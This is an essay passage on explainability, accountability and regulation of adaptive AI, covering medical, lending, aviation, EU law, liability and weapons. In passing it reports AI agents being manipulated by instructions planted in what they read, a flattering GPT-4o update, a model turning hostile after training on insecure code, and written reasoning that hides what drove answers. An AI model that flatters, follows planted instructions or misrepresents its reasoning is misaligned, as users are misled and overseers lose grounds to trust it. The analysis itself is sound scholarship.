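In a 2019 article, Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, defended the use of opaque systems for medical decisions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. They use both drugs because there is good evidence that the drugs work, but plausible medical theories have often been wrong. London concludes that patients may suffer if a hospital insists on a less accurate system because it is easier to explain.

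The comparison with drugs only works if the tests are as good as drug trials. Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how a program learned a rule from hospital records that asthma made pneumonia patients less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A test on further records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients might have died. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. A proper trial might also have revealed it, but only by putting patients at risk.

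An adaptive system may have changed since it passed its trial, so the results may no longer apply to it, whereas the results of an old aspirin trial still apply because aspirin doesn't learn. London's argument can justify using an adaptive system only if somebody keeps testing it or limits how far it can change.

A patient mostly wants to get well, and may be content to hear from a doctor that the system has done better than specialists in trials. An applicant refused a loan or a job may want to check the facts used, find out whether there was discrimination, or learn what would change the decision. If a bank replies that its program is right 95% of the time, the applicant still doesn't know whether this decision is among the other 5%. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, bases the case for explanation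 on this kind of relationship, in which people affected by a decision can demand reasons from those who made it.

Patients are sometimes in the applicant's position too, for instance when a system gives the only available kidney to someone else. So whether a system is used in medicine or banking matters less than what the person needs from it. Tested reliability is enough for someone who only needs to know whether to rely on the system, but someone who needs to challenge a decision must have reasons, though not necessarily complete ones.

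### Whether people meet the same standard

People are not very good at giving the reasons for their choices. In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Matthias remarks that we can't look into other people's heads, so we rely on exams and psychological tests.

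John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard of transparency. When a judge gives reasons for a sentence, we expect to hear about the crime and the law, not the judge's brain activity. They think we should ask for the same sort of explanation from software. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) makes a similar point about soldiers, whose decisions under stress have always been opaque. It adds that an AI system may leave a better record than a person, by storing the information it considered and the options it rejected.

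Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation, and they applied this to automated transport. Driverless cars give some reason to agree. A driver who swerves to avoid a dog has less than a second to think, whereas a car company can spend months deciding how its cars should respond and then put the same software in thousands of them.

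*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, describes other differences between people and AI agents. A colleague who approves a change can be questioned or punished afterwards, but an AI agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless someone has arranged for it to. Software can also produce work faster than people can review it, and outsiders can manipulate an AI agent by planting instructions in what it reads. People often admit that they don't know something, whereas AI systems tend to sound equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds for what they say.

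These differences are better reasons for demanding records and tests than for demanding a full account of a program's inner workings. None of them implies that we should demand such an account, which we could not get from a person. We can also ask more of software than of people because it can provide more. An auditor can rerun a frozen lending program with only the applicant's sex changed, but can't repeat the test on a loan officer who remembers the first application.

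### Signing for what nobody knows

Dykstra, a researcher at RTX BBN Technologies, accepts that no person or organisation will ever fully understand a complex AI system, and asks that they at least be clear about what they don't understand. He calls this "accountable partial understanding" and sets six conditions for it. People must state what their claims cover and assume, back them with evidence that others can inspect, and name someone responsible for each claim. They must also list what remains unknown, give the people involved enough information to act, and keep all of this up to date as the system changes.

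One of his examples is an update to an automated insulin delivery system, which measures a patient's blood sugar and decides how much insulin to give. The update fixes a security flaw, and the manufacturer's tests confirm that the flaw can no longer be exploited. But the tests don't show that the dosing is still safe when the sensor gives noisy readings or the connection fails.

Dykstra wants companies to keep a register of such unknowns. The entries below are invented and are for a version of the system that also adapts its doses to each patient.

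| What nobody knows yet | Evidence so far | Who accepted this, and with what authority | When the acceptance ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether doses are safe with noisy sensor readings | Simulations with accurate sensors only | The chief medical officer, who may approve or block emergency updates | After 30 days |
| Whether doses are safe after the system has adapted to a patient for months | Simulations of one week | The head of product safety, who may switch off the learning | When the learned settings leave the range in the simulations |

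Suppose a patient collapses on day 45 because noisy readings led the system to give too much insulin. Nobody could have predicted that this patient would collapse on that day, and on Matthias's argument there might be nobody to hold responsible. But the register shows that permission to run the update without further tests ended on day 30, so whoever let it continue has to answer for that. If the patient had collapsed on day 10, the chief medical officer would have to explain why closing the security hole was worth the risk, though like the mountain rescue commander, she might have a good explanation.

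The register thus partly fills the role that Matthias gave to the manual. A manual lets an operator accept responsibility for what a machine is known to do, and the register extends this to what nobody knows about the machine. It would not help with a danger that nobody thought to list, and Dykstra concedes that surprises will remain. An investigator would also need a record of what the system did. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes one for groups of AI agents, designed to let investigators trace a harm to its causes.

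Dykstra reports no trial of this framework so far. He suggests that auditors could test a company by changing something, such as software the system depends on, and timing how long the company takes to notice that its old evidence no longer applies. This would be a demanding test for an adaptive system, because its own learning can make the evidence out of date without anyone releasing an update.

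Every entry in the register could also be used against a company in court, and Dykstra acknowledges that the threat of liability, along with commercial competition, encourages companies to record too little. A company might also get a junior engineer to sign, which would create the sort of scapegoat that Elish describes. The entry should therefore name someone who had the power to stop the update.

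## What regulators require of systems that change

Keeping a register like Dykstra's is up to each company, but regulators can bar a system from the market until someone has tested it. Their rules so far rarely depend on predicting exactly what a system will do. European aviation guidance covers only models that stop learning before they enter service, while the FDA lets medical software change if its maker has agreed the changes beforehand. Utah lets an AI act more freely as its record grows. The European Union requires information and human oversight, and makes manufacturers pay for some of the harm their products cause.

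### Approving only frozen models

The European aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover AI that assists people or works alongside them. They apply to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it learns patterns from unlabelled data. EASA has also proposed extending its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to more automated operations in which the user may not be present.

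These categories describe how a model learns, but not when it stops learning. AlphaGo learned partly by reinforcement, but it was a frozen model when it played Lee Sedol. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the new rules build on the second issue of the agency's concept paper on machine learning. That paper covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze by the time of approval. It leaves out online learning, in which the parameters keep changing in service. A company that wanted to fly such a system would have no agreed way to show that it was safe, although this falls short of a ban.

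Freezing a model ensures that the version in flight is the approved one, so the test results still apply. But the world can still change. Suppose a camera system learns to recognise runways, and an airport then repaints its markings in a way the system has never seen. The system will misread the markings on every approach until its maker retrains it and gets the new version approved. A system that learned in service might correct itself after a few landings, but it might also learn a worse error.

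Aviation also gives up adaptation where it might help most, in an aircraft with damage that nobody had planned for. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for passenger flights, where such damage is rare and a mistake can kill hundreds of people. It would be much harder to justify for software that has to keep up with new kinds of fraud every week.

### Agreeing the changes in advance

The FDA allows more change. A manufacturer usually needs new permission before significantly changing a medical device, which would discourage companies from improving software as they collect more data. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that the company can then make the changes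 the plan covers without a new application for each.

Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of a plan: the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The following example is invented, though the FDA used a similar device in its 2019 discussion paper. An intensive care monitor reads heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. Nurses complain that the alarm sounds too often.

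| Part of the plan | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Modification | Retraining on new hospital data to reduce false alarms |
| Method | Test each version on 1,000 recorded emergencies that it has not trained on. Release it only if false alarms fall and it detects at least 90% of all emergencies and 85% of those in patients over 75 |
| Effects | Nurses can respond faster to real alarms. The main danger is missing more emergencies, so every hospital keeps the previous version ready |

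The first retrained version cuts false alarms by a quarter and detects 912 of the 1,000 emergencies. But it detects only 166 of the 200 in patients over 75, or 83%, so the company cannot release it. The next version detects 905 emergencies, including 174 of the 200 in patients over 75, or 87%, and still gives fewer false alarms than the original. The company can release this one without asking the FDA again. If it later wants the monitor to warn of emergencies 15 minutes in advance, it needs a new application, because the plan doesn't cover that. The 2019 discussion paper made the same distinction between changes that need a new application and changes that don't.

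In this example, the company and the FDA rely on a validity prediction, which is that each released version will miss no more than a certain share of emergencies. They don't have to predict which patient will set off the alarm. The plan also requires enough time between learning and updating to run the test.

In return, the FDA gives up examining each version itself and has to trust the company's testing. Even an honest company can end up approving a version that isn't good enough. Suppose it tests 20 such versions, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is then about 64%. The company could guard against this by using a second, previously unused set of recordings to retest any version that passes.

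A plan can also test only for dangers that its authors thought to measure, as OpenAI found with its flattering GPT-4o update.

The *EU AI Act* (2024) takes much the same approach. It defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Under Article 43(4), such a modification requires a new assessment. If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The provider therefore needs to predict the range within which its system will change, but not every step.

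### Widening autonomy in stages

Regulators can also let a system start work under close supervision and relax the supervision if it does well. Since January 2026, an AI from Doctronic has been able to renew prescriptions in Utah for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and that about 10% of later renewals, chosen at random, go to a safety review. Counting each class separately makes sense because success in renewing blood pressure tablets is poor evidence that the system will handle insulin well.

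If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 250 renewals of a class, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. This result helps rule out common errors, but a dangerous mistake that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has about a 78% chance of not appearing among the first 250. If the AI later made ten dangerous renewals, there would be about a 35% chance that the random sample contained none of them.

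The restriction to renewals may therefore protect patients more than the reviews do. Even if the AI chooses badly, it cannot start a patient on a drug that no licensed provider has prescribed, although it could still renew one that the patient should stop taking.

In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) confirms that 11 of the board's 14 members signed it. Utah's AI office cannot waive a rule without the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The doctors on the board evidently wanted more say than this arrangement gave them.

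Under this approach, the first patients bear more of the risk so that later ones can benefit from what the state learns. The approach also relies on physicians staying alert while they approve one correct prescription after another, and experiments on oversight give some reason to doubt that they will.

For a system that changes, the larger problem is deciding which cases to count. If a company updates its model after the 200th renewal, only the last 50 of the first 250 renewals are evidence about the new version. A regulator could restart the count after every significant update. But if the system learned from every patient, the count would never get beyond one, and the regulator would need evidence that the learning itself stays within safe limits.

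### Information and oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies whether or not a system learns, because it defines AI as systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Its strictest requirements are for high-risk systems, which include programs that assess loan applicants or sort job applications.

Article 13 requires the provider to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The instructions must cover its accuracy, its known risks, and any changes the provider has planned. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it goes wrong, overrule it and stop it. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by certain decisions the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that made the decision must provide the explanation,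 even if it bought the system from someone else.

Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. For example, a bank's lending program might wrongly refuse applicants from one district and, like the two-option learner, never receive the evidence that would correct its mistake.

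The bank could correct this by lending to some of those applicants anyway. Lending to 200 of them, chosen at random, would let it estimate the share who repay to within about seven percentage points. But if each loan were €5,000 and half the borrowers repaid nothing, this would cost €500,000. Lending to only 20 would cost a tenth as much, but the margin of error would be about 22 points. The Act doesn't specify how much a bank must spend to reduce the risk "as far as possible". No experiment can determine the amount, because it depends on how much unfairness a society will accept to keep lending cheap.

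Technical standards were supposed to make such duties more precise, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed many of the requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026.

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Article 86, on explaining decisions | From 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 15, for uses such as lending and hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
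| Articles 13, 14 and 15, for AI in products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market and meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

The right to an explanation has therefore come into force before the duty to build systems that their users can interpret. A bank might owe an applicant an explanation even though its supplier does not yet have to provide a system that makes one possible. The bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, because the rules for classifying systems have also been postponed, and a court may have to settle the question.

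Private companies' systems that are on the market before the new dates have to meet the requirements only once their design changes significantly, and it is unclear whether learning counts as a change of design. Suppose a bank starts using a lending program in November 2027 and the program learns from every loan. Three years later it may judge applicants quite differently, although nobody has redesigned it. If learning doesn't count, the program could remain exempt from the rules on learning systems for as long as the bank keeps it.

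The same regulation lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks the Act is meant to address. But a provider can document a system thoroughly and still not know when it will fail. PredictaBoard's assessors were of little use under strict limits on errors, and models' written reasoning doesn't reliably show what influenced their answers. A legal duty to inform users of a system's limits can make a company disclose the limits it knows about and perhaps look harder for others, but it can't make the company use a method that researchers haven't yet developed.

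The Act partly makes up for this by requiring providers to keep monitoring systems after release. It also requires them and their customers to keep automatic logs for at least six months. These logs would help an investigator, but they don't preserve the model itself. If an applicant complained after a year, both the logs and any saved copy of the model might be gone.

### A refused phone contract

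European data protection law already requires explanations of fully automated decisions, and a dispute over a mobile phone contract has clarified what those explanations must contain. An Austrian operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it sent her a score showing that she was very creditworthy and said it had given equal weight to certain facts about her. This did not explain why the operator had refused her as insufficiently creditworthy.

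In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a woman whose credit had been assessed automatically was entitled to know the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The company could not just send her a complex formula or a list of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also could not refuse because the calculation was complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

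This standard is sensible. It avoids Yampolskiy's dilemma between accurate and comprehensible explanations, and a company can meet it by rerunning the model on altered inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible account of how such systems generally work. For a system that learns, they imply that the company must explain the version that assessed the customer, not the current one.

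CK also needed a way to check whether the explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that Dun & Bradstreet give her a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after her own, all produced by the same calculation rule. She could then have seen whether people with similar data received similar scores. But if the company's program learned from every case, no two scores on the list would come from exactly the same rule, and her lawyers would not know whether two customers' scores differed because of their data or because the rule had changed.

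Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company must show the disputed information to the competent authority or a court, which then weighs the interests involved and decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. This is less open, since customers may have to rely on a judge or official to check the explanation for them. It may still work better than sending them a formula, if the judge can get expert help.

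The ruling does not require a company to make good decisions. A company could truthfully tell a customer that it would have approved her if she had a different address. She would then know why she was refused but still not have a phone. The explanation would at least give her grounds to challenge the use of her address.

### Making the manufacturer pay

A legislator can also leave prediction to the manufacturer and make the manufacturer pay if the prediction is wrong. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability does this for products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. In judging this, a court must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

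The directive's recitals, in the version published by the Council of the European Union, state more explicitly that a manufacturer who designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The maker of Matthias's robot dog therefore could not avoid liability for the child's injuries by showing that nobody had taught the dog to gallop, or simply by listing every conceivable side effect. An entry in a register like Dykstra's might show who accepted a risk, but it would not make the product any safer in law.

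Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. Learning systems change after sale, so their manufacturers could often use this defence, and the directive therefore removes it for software that remains within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control if it can still supply updates. The recitals add that continuous learning may amount to a substantial modification, in which case the law treats the product as newly marketed when the modification occurs.

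Manufacturers are still not liable for a defect if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was in their control, was not advanced enough for anyone to discover it. A company whose model became hostile after training on insecure code might have used this defence in 2024, but not now that the effect is known. The defence therefore leaves a small part of Matthias's responsibility gap open.

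The directive also covers only death and injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of private data. Matthias's executive, who lost money because an adaptive lift kept him waiting, could not claim under it, and neither could someone whom a program wrongly refused a loan. People who suffer only financial loss have to rely on contracts, discrimination law or negligence law, and may have to show that somebody was at fault.

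### Proving that software was to blame

An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. An engineer can examine the pieces of a kettle that exploded, but if a system learns, the version that did the harm may no longer exist, and testing another version may reveal nothing wrong, as with Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent.

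Proof can be almost as hard with a frozen model. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, and the patient's expert obtains the exact model and question. If the model's output is partly random and it gives the dangerous answer once in 200 tries, an expert who asks the question 100 times has a 61% chance of never seeing that answer. The expert would need about 600 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A log of the original answer would be better evidence than any number of repetitions.

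Even when nobody disputes what the software did, it may be impossible to tell whom it harmed. Suppose a frozen program misses five out of 100 tumours, while a reasonably safe one would have missed four of the same five. A court might well find the program defective. But each of the five patients has only a one in five chance of being the one the safer program would have helped, so none of them can show that the defect probably caused their injury, although it certainly injured one of them. Better explanations of the model would not help, because the uncertainty is about what the safer program would have done for each patient.

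The directive makes proof easier for claimants. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it has, and the court can require it to present that evidence in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned. According to the recitals, failing to equip a product with legally required logging counts as breaking those rules, so a company can't always benefit from having kept no records.

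If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court will then presume it, though the manufacturer can try to prove the opposite. This would help the patient with the chatbot, whose log contains a dangerous answer that the expert cannot reproduce, but not the five patients with missed tumours, because a one-in-five chance would not ordinarily count as likely.

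Compensation also comes only after the harm. The threat of paying it may make companies more careful, but how much depends on how many victims sue and win. A manufacturer whose defect slightly raises the risk for thousands of people might never face a successful claim. Regulators can deal with such a defect better than courts because they can examine the error rate across all patients and order the company to fix the defect without deciding whom it injured.

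### Predictable weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. A group of government experts, which decides by consensus, was assigned to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. No treaty specifically about autonomous weapons is in force.

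Predictability has been a central demand in the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wanted limits on the targets of the remaining weapons, and on where, for how long and on what scale armies may use them.

The requirement concerns a weapon's effects, so a commander doesn't have to predict each of its actions. Suppose a drone is programmed to attack only tanks, in one valley, for 30 minutes. Its commander may not know which tank it will hit, but can be fairly sure, because of the limits on time and area, that it won't attack a town in the next valley. Those limits don't stop the drone from mistaking a school bus for a tank. They only reduce the number of buses it is likely to encounter, so the commander would also need evidence of how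 often it makes that mistake in similar conditions.

A ban worded this way would leave governments to argue over how much prediction is enough. They would also find it hard to check one another, since an army is unlikely to publish tests that reveal its weapons' weaknesses. A weapon that learned during a mission would be especially hard to approve, because tests done before launch would apply only until it changed. Armies that accepted the ban would therefore give up some ability to adapt when an enemy changed its camouflage or tactics.

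An army can demand a weapon that its own side can predict without making it predictable to the enemy, at least until the enemy captures one. The commander can have the drone's software, settings and test results, while the enemy sees only what the drone does. Some might otherwise worry that a predictable weapon would be easy to evade, as a predictable player is easy to beat at matching pennies.
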